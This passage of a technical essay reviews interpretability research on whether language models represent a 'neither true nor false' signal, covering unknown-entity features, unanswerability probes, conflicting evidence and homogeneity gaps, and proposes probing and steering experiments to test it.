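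There is better causal evidence for a signal closer to "neither", one that tracks whether a model can recall facts about a person, place or work. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

They did not train a probe on labelled statements. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

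**h** ≈ *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + … + **b**

Most of the numbers *a*ⱼ are zero for any given token. Each direction **d**ⱼ is called a feature, and it is active when *a*ⱼ is above zero. Nobody decides in advance what a feature represents, so the researcher must find out which texts activate it.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest. These labels depend on what each model can recall, so they measure an information gap more directly than invented names do, although a model may sometimes guess correctly.

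They then compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names. A feature active on 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones, for example, would have a separation score of 0.75 for players. To find features that work for players, films, cities and songs alike, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types and selected the top one. The best features were in the middle layers.

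The selected feature for unknown entities in the smaller Gemma model was active on "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Every word in these names is common, so the feature can't just be detecting strange spelling. Features for unknown entities were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, although a few of the titles may have appeared in that data by coincidence.

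To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. They added each feature to the activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction, and did the same with ten random features for comparison. Adding the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% for all four entity types. Adding the known-entity feature lowered them only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction.

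This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the truth directions because it includes removal as well as addition and measures the model's answers. But the shifts were about twice as long as the activations, and shifts that large could have effects that the feature never has in normal use. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The refusal counts come from questions about unknown entities, where a refusal is the right response. For known entities, the main evidence is one example in which steering made the model refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player.

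Ferrando and colleagues also traced how the feature might work. Attention heads move information between tokens. Early heads gather information from the whole name into its last token, and later heads copy facts about the entity from there to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. The unknown-entity feature makes these later heads attend less to the name, so it can block the recall of facts without representing any particular statement about the entity.

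Ferrando and colleagues tested their interventions only in English. A follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, tried similar interventions in Arabic. Steering worked even when the model had wrong information, such as when it confidently answered that the Eiffel Tower is in Dubai. When the Arabic features were at three times their normal strength or more, German, Spanish, Polish and Dutch words appeared in the output, which shows that strong steering can easily damage the output in ways unrelated to the question.

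### Refusal as the default

A larger commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, seems to have a related mechanism. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model has circuits, or groups of features that act on one another, that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar entities. According to the paper's summary, these circuits determine whether the model answers a factual question or says it doesn't know.

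A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a circuit that favours declining to answer and is active by default. Features for a known entity, such as Michael Jordan, suppress it. But the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to suppress the circuit even when the model lacks the fact needed to answer, and the model then makes something up.

The default circuit bears on two of the rival explanations of "neither", because a model that refuses unless something suppresses the refusal needs no separate signal for missing information. The absence of a "known" signal is enough. The Gemma results suggest otherwise, since Ferrando and colleagues found a feature there that activates on unknown names. Both findings can be right, because they concern different models and one model could have both mechanisms. But a model's refusal to answer about unknown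 entities doesn't by itself show that it has a positive signal for "unknown".

### A judgement about names or about statements

The unknown-entity features could well be what the is-neither probe detects. In "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", the completing part ends with the last token of an unknown name, which is where Ferrando and colleagues found their features. The features also work across types of entity, so a probe that relied on them could transfer from cities to drugs. In the chat version of Gemma-7B, the is-neither probe already performed well in early layers, while the is-true and is-false probes did best around layer 17. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that early layers may be especially sensitive to rare or unfamiliar combinations of tokens.

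If this is right, the is-neither probe has found something that models use, rather than just a quirk of how the names were generated. One could argue that an information gap requires nothing more. A model that can recall nothing about Staakess has no basis for saying whether it is in Marbate.

But support is a property of statements, and a model can recognise a name without having support for what a statement says about it. In the Karpathy example, the model recognises the name but lacks the fact, so a signal for missing support should be active, while a signal for unknown names should not. In the default circuit, the model's behaviour depends on whether it recognises the name. A statement can also have support when the name in it is unknown, as in "The name Staakess begins with an S".

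Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* that internal states encode only patterns of knowledge recall, not truthfulness. That is hard to reconcile with truth directions that transfer between topics. But even if other directions do represent truth, the is-neither probe might track whether recall succeeds for a name.

I think the entity reading is the more likely explanation of the probe's success, because the training data for "neither" always pair missing support with invented names. It isn't certain, because Ferrando and colleagues also found features that seem to represent uncertainty and predict wrong answers, which suggests that models may represent more than whether a name is familiar.

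Both research groups studied Llama 3.1 8B, so one could easily run the is-neither probe and the unknown-entity feature on the same sentences and see whether their scores correlate, particularly for real places that the model knows little about. Removing the feature's direction from the activations and testing the probe again would show how much of the probe's accuracy depends on that direction. If a new probe trained on the altered activations did just as well, the activations must contain other information that distinguishes the neither statements.

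### Steering along is-neither

None of this work shows what happens when one adds the is-neither direction to a statement the model has the information to judge. If the model uses the direction to mark missing support, adding it should make the model answer "unknown" about facts it normally gets right.

The experiment should begin with facts the model answers correctly under several wordings, such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and false versions it rejects. Each statement should be followed by a question on whether it is true, false or unknown, with the options in varying order. The shift should be applied at "Latvia", where the probe was trained to detect its signal.

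The natural spread of the probe's scores can set the dose. Let *g* be the difference between the average is-neither score of neither statements and that of known facts, both measured at the completing part. The shift is then

**h**′ = **h** + *d* (*g* / |**θ**|²) **θ**

which raises the score by exactly *dg*. At *d* = 1, a typical known fact gets the score of a typical neither statement. If nothing happens until *d* is 5 or 10, the model is in a state that it probably never reaches when reading ordinary text, and a change in its answers would mean little.

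A rise in the probability of "unknown" is not enough to show that the model uses the signal, because a shift that damages the model's processing can also cause one. Suppose that before the shift the model gives 90% to "true", 6% to "false" and 4% to "unknown". If the shift makes the model unable to distinguish between the answers, each gets about 33%, and "unknown" becomes about eight times as probable without any signal for missing support. A more convincing result would be 50%, 6% and 44%, where probability moves from "true" to "unknown" and "false" doesn't change. Random directions of the same length should not produce this pattern. The researcher should also check that the shift doesn't impair simple arithmetic or the prediction of ordinary text.

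| Result of adding is-neither to known facts | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| "Unknown" rises, "false" does not, other tasks remain intact | The model uses the direction to withhold a verdict |
| "False" rises for true statements | The model treats the direction as a form of falsehood |
| All three answers become about equally probable | General damage |
| No change at moderate doses | The model doesn't use the direction here, or uses it in a non-linear way |

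The first result would still leave open whether the direction concerns names or statements. One could test this by stating the fact earlier in the prompt, so that the model can copy it instead of recalling it. The answer should return to "true" if the shift only blocks recall, but "unknown" should remain common if the shift marks the statement as lacking support. Statements such as "The name Riga begins with an R" offer a second test, since they also require no facts about the city.

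The opposite test is to subtract is-neither from sentences about Staakess. If the model relies on the direction, it should answer "unknown" less often. It might then guess, answering "true" and "false" about equally often, much as the known-entity feature led Gemma to invent facts about Wilson Brown. If it nearly always answered "false", that would fit Russell's view of such sentences, although many models may prefer "false" when they have to guess.

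Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the obvious model to start with, since the layers that work for classifying and those that work for steering matched best in the Llama chat models. Including the base model, which has no chat training, would also help. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained on the base model, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat model, and they suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. An is-neither direction might likewise be readable in both models but change the answers only in the chat model, which has learned to answer "I don't know".

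## Whether one signal covers different kinds of "neither"

If models have a general signal for "neither", it should appear for more than invented names. It can also be tested on fiction, unanswerable questions, conflicting evidence and sentences that lack a truth value. Researchers have studied all four, but some studies examined activations while others only collected answers, and few trained a probe on one kind and tested it on another.

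### Fiction against invented names

Like the sentence about Staakess, "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" describes a city that doesn't exist. But Bikini Bottom is the setting of a popular cartoon, so the name probably appears many times in models' training data. A signal for statements without a real-world truth value should be active for both sentences, whereas a signal for unfamiliar names should be active only for the one about Staakess.

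Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds in the activations of sixteen models. This was the first version of the familiarity study mentioned earlier, which they later extended and retitled. They filled the usual templates with fictional cities from books, films and games; drugs and diseases from sources such as a mock medical guide; and nouns from Dothraki, Na'vi and Roald Dahl's made-up English.

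They used the is-true probe for the new statements, not the is-neither probe. After training it as usual, they retrained it with a wider definition of "true" that also covered the statements with invented names, the fictional statements, or random activations. The model's activations stayed the same throughout. They measured how far the probe's direction turned and its offset moved, and counted how many true statements about real things ended up on the other side of its decision boundary.

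The number of true statements that lose their label depends on where the relabelled statements lie. Suppose false, neither and true statements sat at −1, 0 and 1 on a single axis. The first probe would put its cut-off at 1/2 and the retrained probe at −1/2, so a true statement at 1 would keep its label. Many true statements can lose their label only if the probe must change direction to fit the relabelled statements.

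In the 2025 version, invented names rotated the direction most, by almost 90 degrees in Word Definitions. In that dataset, 41% of the true statements switched between "true" and "not true", and four in five of those went from "true" to "not true". The table shows the share of true statements that switched in each version of the study.

| Also counted as true | Cities, 2025 | Drugs, 2025 | Words, 2025 | Cities, revised | Drugs, revised | Words, revised |
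|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 4.9% | 12.2% | 40.6% | 4.3% | 8.6% | 15.0% |
| Fiction | 1.1% | 1.2% | 9.0% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 12.3% |
| Random activations | 2.9% | 4.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% | 4.3% | 7.8% |

These shares follow from the published counts, which don't always match the published percentages. For fictional words, for example, the 2025 version gives 8.2%.

Dies and colleagues concluded in 2025 that a model's familiarity with the content determines how stable its representation of truth is. Part of the difference between statements with invented names and fictional statements may come from group size. In City Locations, they relabelled 1,752 statements with invented names and 700 fictional ones, and a larger group has more influence on the probe. Group size can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups were similar in size in Medical Indications (1,000 and 804),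 and invented names still caused ten times as many changes there.

The revised version, with 21 models, fits the conclusion less well. Invented names and fiction now cause equally many changes for cities, and the differences for drugs and words are small. The five added models can't explain this. In Word Definitions, sixteen models had withdrawn the label "true" 3,233 times because of invented names, but 21 models did so only 522 times. Something in the training or the data must have changed. One possible cause is the second set of invented names, modelled on fictional ones, which stayed "not true" when the first set became "true". A probe that turned towards unfamiliar names in general would get the second set wrong, so it may hardly turn.

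The models' answers still differ, since statements about invented places made models reject about twice as many true city statements as familiar fiction did. The claim about familiarity therefore now rests much more on the models' answers than on their activations.

The 2025 version also measured how far apart the groups' last-token activations are, using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the values of one group would have to move to match those of another. For cities, statements with invented names were at a distance of 0.58 from the true statements, and fiction was at 2.28. The direct distance from true statements to fiction can't be longer than the route through invented names, so invented names and fiction must be at least 2.28 − 0.58 = 1.70 apart. Statements with invented names are therefore much closer to true statements about real cities than to fiction.

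That rules out a single tight cluster of "neither" statements, but they could still share a signal, because the distance averages over thousands of dimensions and a signal might occupy only one. Fiction was also further from the true statements than random activations were (1.37), which suggests that something besides truth or familiarity separates it, perhaps style or the form of the names.

The direct test would be to train an is-neither probe on invented names and run it on fiction. Dies and colleagues had the data for this, but they evaluate only the is-true probe in both versions of their paper.

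### Questions without an answer

Suppose a model has to say when a bridge opened, using a passage that never mentions the date. Information is missing here too, but from the passage rather than from what the model learned in training, and every word in the question can be familiar to the model.

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, found that models usually answered unanswerable questions anyway. On a dataset of real search queries, Flan-T5 scored 5.7 out of 100 at recognising the unanswerable ones. When the prompt mentioned that a question might have no answer, it scored 85.6. Even without this hint, a linear classifier could tell the two kinds of question apart from the model's activations. Slobodkin and colleagues trained the classifier on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, using the activation of the first token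 of the model's answer. A classifier trained on one dataset also worked on others.

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) describes a single direction, computed from the difference between class averages. The strongest rival method did slightly better on its training dataset, but this direction generalized better to new datasets. Adding the direction to the activations made the model decline to answer. The direction worked only "to some extent" on questions that were not about a passage.

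All of these datasets lack an answer for the same reason, that the passage omits it. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested whether a probe also transfers when the reason changes. They used two datasets for each of three reasons:

- a math problem leaves out a quantity (SUM and UMWP);
- a passage leaves out the answer (SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue);
- nobody knows the answer, as with "Did we invent math or discover it?" (SelfAware and KUQ).

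Linear probes were trained on the activation of the last prompt token in six chat models of 8 to 31 billion parameters. Each probe was then tested on the other datasets without adjustment. The table gives the range of AUROC across models, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Training and test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Between the two math datasets | 0.77–0.97 |
| Between the two passage datasets | 0.77–0.90 |
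| Between math and SQuAD 2.0, layer chosen on four datasets | 0.66–0.94 |
| Between math and SQuAD 2.0, layer chosen on six datasets | 0.38–0.94 |
| Between math and MuSiQue, layer chosen on six datasets | 0.17–0.90 |
| From SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |
| From SelfAware to SUM, word cues removed | 0.53–0.80 |

Probes transferred well between questions that were unanswerable for the same reason. Transfer between math and passage questions depended heavily on the model and the layer. An AUROC of 0.17 is worse than chance, since the probe scored the answerable question as more likely to be unanswerable in 83% of comparisons between an answerable question and an unanswerable one.

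The probes trained on unanswerable questions scored about 0.995 on their own dataset and near chance on SUM, but they may not have found a separate signal. SelfAware and KUQ have the same weakness as the statements with invented names. Their answerable questions come from collections of factual questions, while other people wrote the unanswerable ones separately. A classifier that uses only which words occur reaches 0.94 on either dataset and transfers from one to the other at about 0.9.

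Kamiński and colleagues therefore removed the part of each activation that they could predict from the question's words, then retrained the probes. The probes still separated SelfAware's questions at 0.81 to 0.92, so wording had not been the only signal. Transfer to SUM rose in all six models, and in three it passed the 0.65 threshold they had set beforehand. In those three, the word cues had apparently obscured something that the two kinds of question share. Training does little to push a probe toward a general signal if wording alone separates the training data.

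The same could happen with "neither" statements. An is-neither probe trained on statements with unfamiliar names like Staakess might learn to detect the names, because that is easier. It might then fail on "It rained in Riga on 3 June 2026" even if the model had a general signal for missing support. So if a probe trained on the original data failed to transfer, that would not refute Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's claim.

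Comparing directions was also inconclusive. Measured by plain angles, the direction for questions nobody can answer was farther from the other two than they were from each other in all six models. Kamiński and colleagues then rescaled the activations so that the dimensions that varied most no longer dominated. After that, the direction was not significantly farther away in any model, and in three it was significantly closer. They conclude that probes transfer when questions are unanswerable for the same reason, but leave open whether models represent different reasons separately.

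Probes can also fail to transfer when the format changes. In another experiment, users revealed the details of a task one message at a time, and the probe had to detect when the model had enough information. Probes trained on single questions scored between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of four models at the middle and late layers, where they had worked best before. New probes trained on the conversations reached about 0.93, but a classifier that counted the words in the user's messages did just as well.

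These activation results are the closest existing evidence on whether one signal covers several kinds of "neither". However, they concern questions, which are never true or false. The probe also reads the activation just before the answer begins, so it may detect that the model is about to decline, which could look similar across very different questions.

### Conflicting evidence

A claim can also be unsettled because there is evidence on both sides. Neutrosophic logic gives such a claim separate degrees of truth (T), indeterminacy (I) and falsity (F), which need not add up to 1. Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026), in *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, looked for these degrees in the activations of Qwen3.5-4B.

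They trained no probe. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation from the middle of a model into words. Changing the activation **h** at layer ℓ slightly also changes the activation at the last layer, and the matrix **J**ℓ records how much, averaged over many texts. The lens computes

lens(**h**) = Unembed(**J**ℓ **h**)

where Unembed is the model's own last step, which turns a final activation into scores for every token in the vocabulary. The result indicates which words the activation inclines the model to produce. Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues added up the probabilities of words such as "true" and "correct" for T, "false" and "myth" for F, and "unclear" and "disputed" for I, and took the logarithm of each sum.

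The first set had twenty items in each of three conditions. In the conflict condition, a reliable source stated a fact, a weaker source denied it, and the prompt ended with "Therefore, the claim that … is". In the second, a user stated a common myth as a belief, and the prompt ended with "Based on my belief, the answer to whether … is". In the third, the prompt was a plain factual sentence to complete, such as one about the currency of the country shaped like a boot.

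The results seemed to strongly support a third signal. Words of doubt were up to several thousand times as probable for the myths as for the factual sentences. In the conflict condition, the probability of words of refutation rose even more, then fell towards the last layer, as if the later layers were suppressing a verdict.

But the three conditions also differed in grammar. The phrase "The answer to whether … is" makes words like "depends" likely, whatever the topic. So Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues made a second set, in which the weaker source agreed with the reliable one and the user's beliefs were true. In this set, words of doubt were about as probable for true beliefs as for myths, and the difference was not significant at any layer. The prompts with agreeing sources were enough to produce most of the rise in refuting words. When the model was allowed to continue after the conflict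 prompts, it stated a verdict in 17 of 20 cases, so it wasn't suppressing anything.

One measure survived, the balance between refutation and support:

*B* = log₁₀ F − log₁₀ T

If refuting words have a total probability of 3% and supporting words 0.1%, *B* is about 1.5. *B* was around +1.5 when the sources conflicted and −1.6 when they agreed. Its sign identified the condition correctly for 18 of 20 conflicting items and 17 of 20 agreeing ones. With so few items, 18 of 20 is compatible with a long-run accuracy between about 70% and 97%. *B* may also reflect something simpler than a weighing of evidence, since one prompt contains a denial and the other a confirmation just before the point where the lens reads the activation.

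The part of the measurement that corresponds to "neither" failed its control, leaving a single scale from true to false. This is only weak evidence against a third signal. The control for words of doubt compared myths with true beliefs, but both are settled, so neither should lead a well-informed model to produce such words. A better test would use undecided claims, or two equally reliable sources that contradict each other. The lens also can't detect a signal that the model never puts into words.

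Smarandache founded neutrosophic logic, and the journal, *Neutrosophic Sets and Systems*, is devoted to it, so one should treat the paper's theoretical claims with some caution. Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues attribute the correction to the independence of the three degrees. But they acknowledge that *B*, a ratio of two word probabilities, would be the same if the degrees had to add up to 1, so one can accept the result without accepting neutrosophic logic. The failed controls are more credible than the theory because they went against what the researchers hoped to find.

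A single degree of indeterminacy may also hide differences between kinds of "neither". In *From Scalars to Tensors*, Mason (2026) asked five models to rate statements for truth, indeterminacy and falsity. This measures only the models' answers. Mistral Medium 3.1 usually gave the same ratings (0, 1 and 0) to the paradox "This sentence is false", a claim about whether the number of stars is even, and a claim about future rain. When Mason also asked what it could not evaluate, the model gave different reasons, such as self-reference for the paradox and the impossibility of counting for the stars. He infers that the model distinguishes these cases and that the ratings hide the distinction.

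The evidence for that inference is weak. Mason used one statement of each kind and compared the words in the reasons, but a model would use different words for stars and for sentences even if it did not distinguish ignorance from paradox. The warning still applies to probes with a single is-neither class, because success on several kinds would not prove that the kinds share a signal.

### Groups that fit the description only in part

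Plural sentences about mixed groups allow a test for truth-value gaps. Suppose a card shows five hearts, of which three are red. "The hearts are red" doesn't seem true, but neither does "The hearts aren't red". Linguists call this the homogeneity gap. A sentence of the form "the X are P" is

- true if every X is P;
- false if no X is P;
- neither otherwise.

The gap disappears when the sentence contains "all". "All the hearts are red" is false of this card, and "Not all the hearts are red" is true.

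*Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called HomogeneityNLI, built from this contrast. It has 100 scenarios with ten items each. Every item states the facts, for example that three of five hearts were red and two were not, and then asks whether a sentence is true, false or neither. The study tested seven open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and recorded only their answers.

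The models almost always judged the facts correctly. In the zero-shot test, without further instructions, they were at least 95% accurate when all or none of the hearts were red, and at least 96% accurate on "all" and "not all" sentences about mixed groups. But on average, they called both "The hearts were red" and "The hearts weren't red" neither true nor false in only 5% of the mixed scenarios. The best model, Gemma-2-9B, did so in 15%, and Mistral-7B never did.

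The models answered "neither" more often for the plain sentence (40%) than for the negated one (8%), which they called false 84% of the time. For the plain sentence, "neither" was most common when about half the group had the property (56%, compared with 30–34% otherwise). This pattern would be expected if the models placed the sentence on a scale from false to true and answered "neither" near the middle. If they had a separate category for mixed groups, there would be no obvious reason for their answers to differ between three red hearts out of five and one or four.

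Nakshbandi and colleagues then tried three kinds of help. The table shows the average over all seven models.

| Prompt | Both sentences "neither" | Both sentences "false" |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 5% | 38% |
| The rule stated | 11% | 53% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1% | 55% |
| Each member listed first | 14% | not uniform across models |

Almost all of the improvement from stating the rule comes from Yi-1.5-9B, which went from 1% to 56%, while the average of the other six models fell from about 5% to 3%. Llama-3.1-8B called both sentences false in 54% of scenarios before being told that they were neither, and in 99% afterward. Listing the members helped a little more often but damaged other answers. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on uniform groups fell from 100% to 79%, and another model's answers broke down altogether.

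Step-by-step reasoning worsened the results because models replaced the sentence with a different one. When they called the plain sentence false, 92% of their explanations had restated it with "all", "every" or "each". Mistral-7B, for instance, took "The dogs barked" to mean that all the dogs barked, and concluded that it was false because some had not. The models thus correctly identified when the sentence would be true, but treated every other case as false. However, their written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, and the prompt had mentioned "all", "some" and "none".

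One could also question the scoring. The prompt told each model to act as a "strict logician", which may favour a logic with only two values. In experiments where people could answer only yes or no, most adults rejected both sentences, as these models often did. But adults often choose a middle answer when they have one, and the models had one here.

These results make it unlikely that the models use a signal for truth-value gaps when they answer, but such a signal could exist without affecting their answers. The models that Slobodkin and colleagues tested answered questions even when their activations marked those questions as unanswerable. The parallel is imperfect because those models improved greatly once the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable. Nakshbandi and colleagues offered "neither" from the start, and six of seven models still rarely used it for both sentences.

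Reading the activations would settle this. Four of the seven models (the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) are among the sixteen that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad probed, so an easy first step would be to run their is-neither probes on the 1,000 items. If a probe labelled mixed groups "neither" where the model answered "false", that would be evidence of a signal the model doesn't express. If it didn't, we could conclude little, because the probe's training data contained only invented names and no preceding facts.

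### Training on one kind and testing on the others

Training an is-neither probe on one kind of "neither" and testing it on the rest would settle this. The data must avoid the confounds that spoiled the earlier comparisons, especially unfamiliar names, separate sources and differences in grammar. The hearts example makes this possible. Each item starts with "Five hearts were drawn on the card" and ends with "The hearts were red", and changing the text in between can put that last sentence in any of the classes.

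| Sentence in between | Class of "The hearts were red" |
|---|---|
| Every one of them was red. | true |
| None of them was red. | false |
| Nobody noted their colour. | neither, information missing |
| One witness saw only red hearts, and an equally reliable one saw no red hearts. | neither, evidence conflicts |
| Three of them were red and two were not. | neither, mixed group |

The probe reads the activation at the final "red", which is the same word in every class. Researchers would need several hundred scenarios, with different objects and properties and several wordings for each middle sentence. Otherwise the probe could learn to associate the word "nobody" with the "neither" class.

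An alternative final sentence, "There were hearts on the card", is true in all five cases. If the probe labels it "neither" whenever the colour is unknown, the probe is responding to the preceding text rather than to the statement it is supposed to judge.

The same design can include invented names. The context "Five dostabs were drawn on the card. Every one of them was red" makes the statement "The dostabs were red" true, so unfamiliar names can appear equally often in every class. Familiar fictional words such as "snozzberries" can replace "dostabs". The original statements about Staakess and Bikini Bottom can then serve as additional test sets.

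The procedure has four steps:

1. Train one is-neither probe for each kind, using true statements, false statements and that kind only.
2. Choose the layer from the training kind alone.
3. Test each probe on new scenarios of its own kind.
4. Test the unchanged probe on every other kind, comparing neither statements separately with true and with false ones.

The third step matters because a transfer can also fail when the second kind has no signal to detect. Suppose a probe trained on missing information scores an AUROC of 0.55 on mixed groups. If a probe trained on mixed groups scores 0.95 there, the activations contain a signal for mixed groups that the first probe missed. If the second probe also scores 0.55, that layer probably has no linear signal for mixed groups.

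| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Every probe works on every kind | One shared signal, or a shared readiness to answer "neither" |
| Missing information and conflict transfer to each other, but not to mixed groups | A signal for unsettled evidence, not for missing truth values |
| Each probe works only on its own kind | Separate signals, or a separate confound in each dataset |
| A probe trained on Staakess fails elsewhere, but the others work on Staakess | The first probe learned names, although the statements also carry a broader signal |

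The third result would need a follow-up, since Kamiński and colleagues found that word cues can hide what two kinds of "neither" statement share. One could remove the part of each activation that the words predict, then train a probe on all kinds but one and test it on the kind left out. Training on several kinds makes a shared signal more useful to the probe relative to a confound that occurs in only one kind.

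The first result is also ambiguous, because a model about to answer "neither" may have similar activations whatever its reason. HomogeneityNLI offers a way to separate the two explanations, since the models it tested mostly answer "false" when a mixed group calls for "neither". If a probe trained only on missing information labelled those items "neither", it could not be detecting the upcoming answer.
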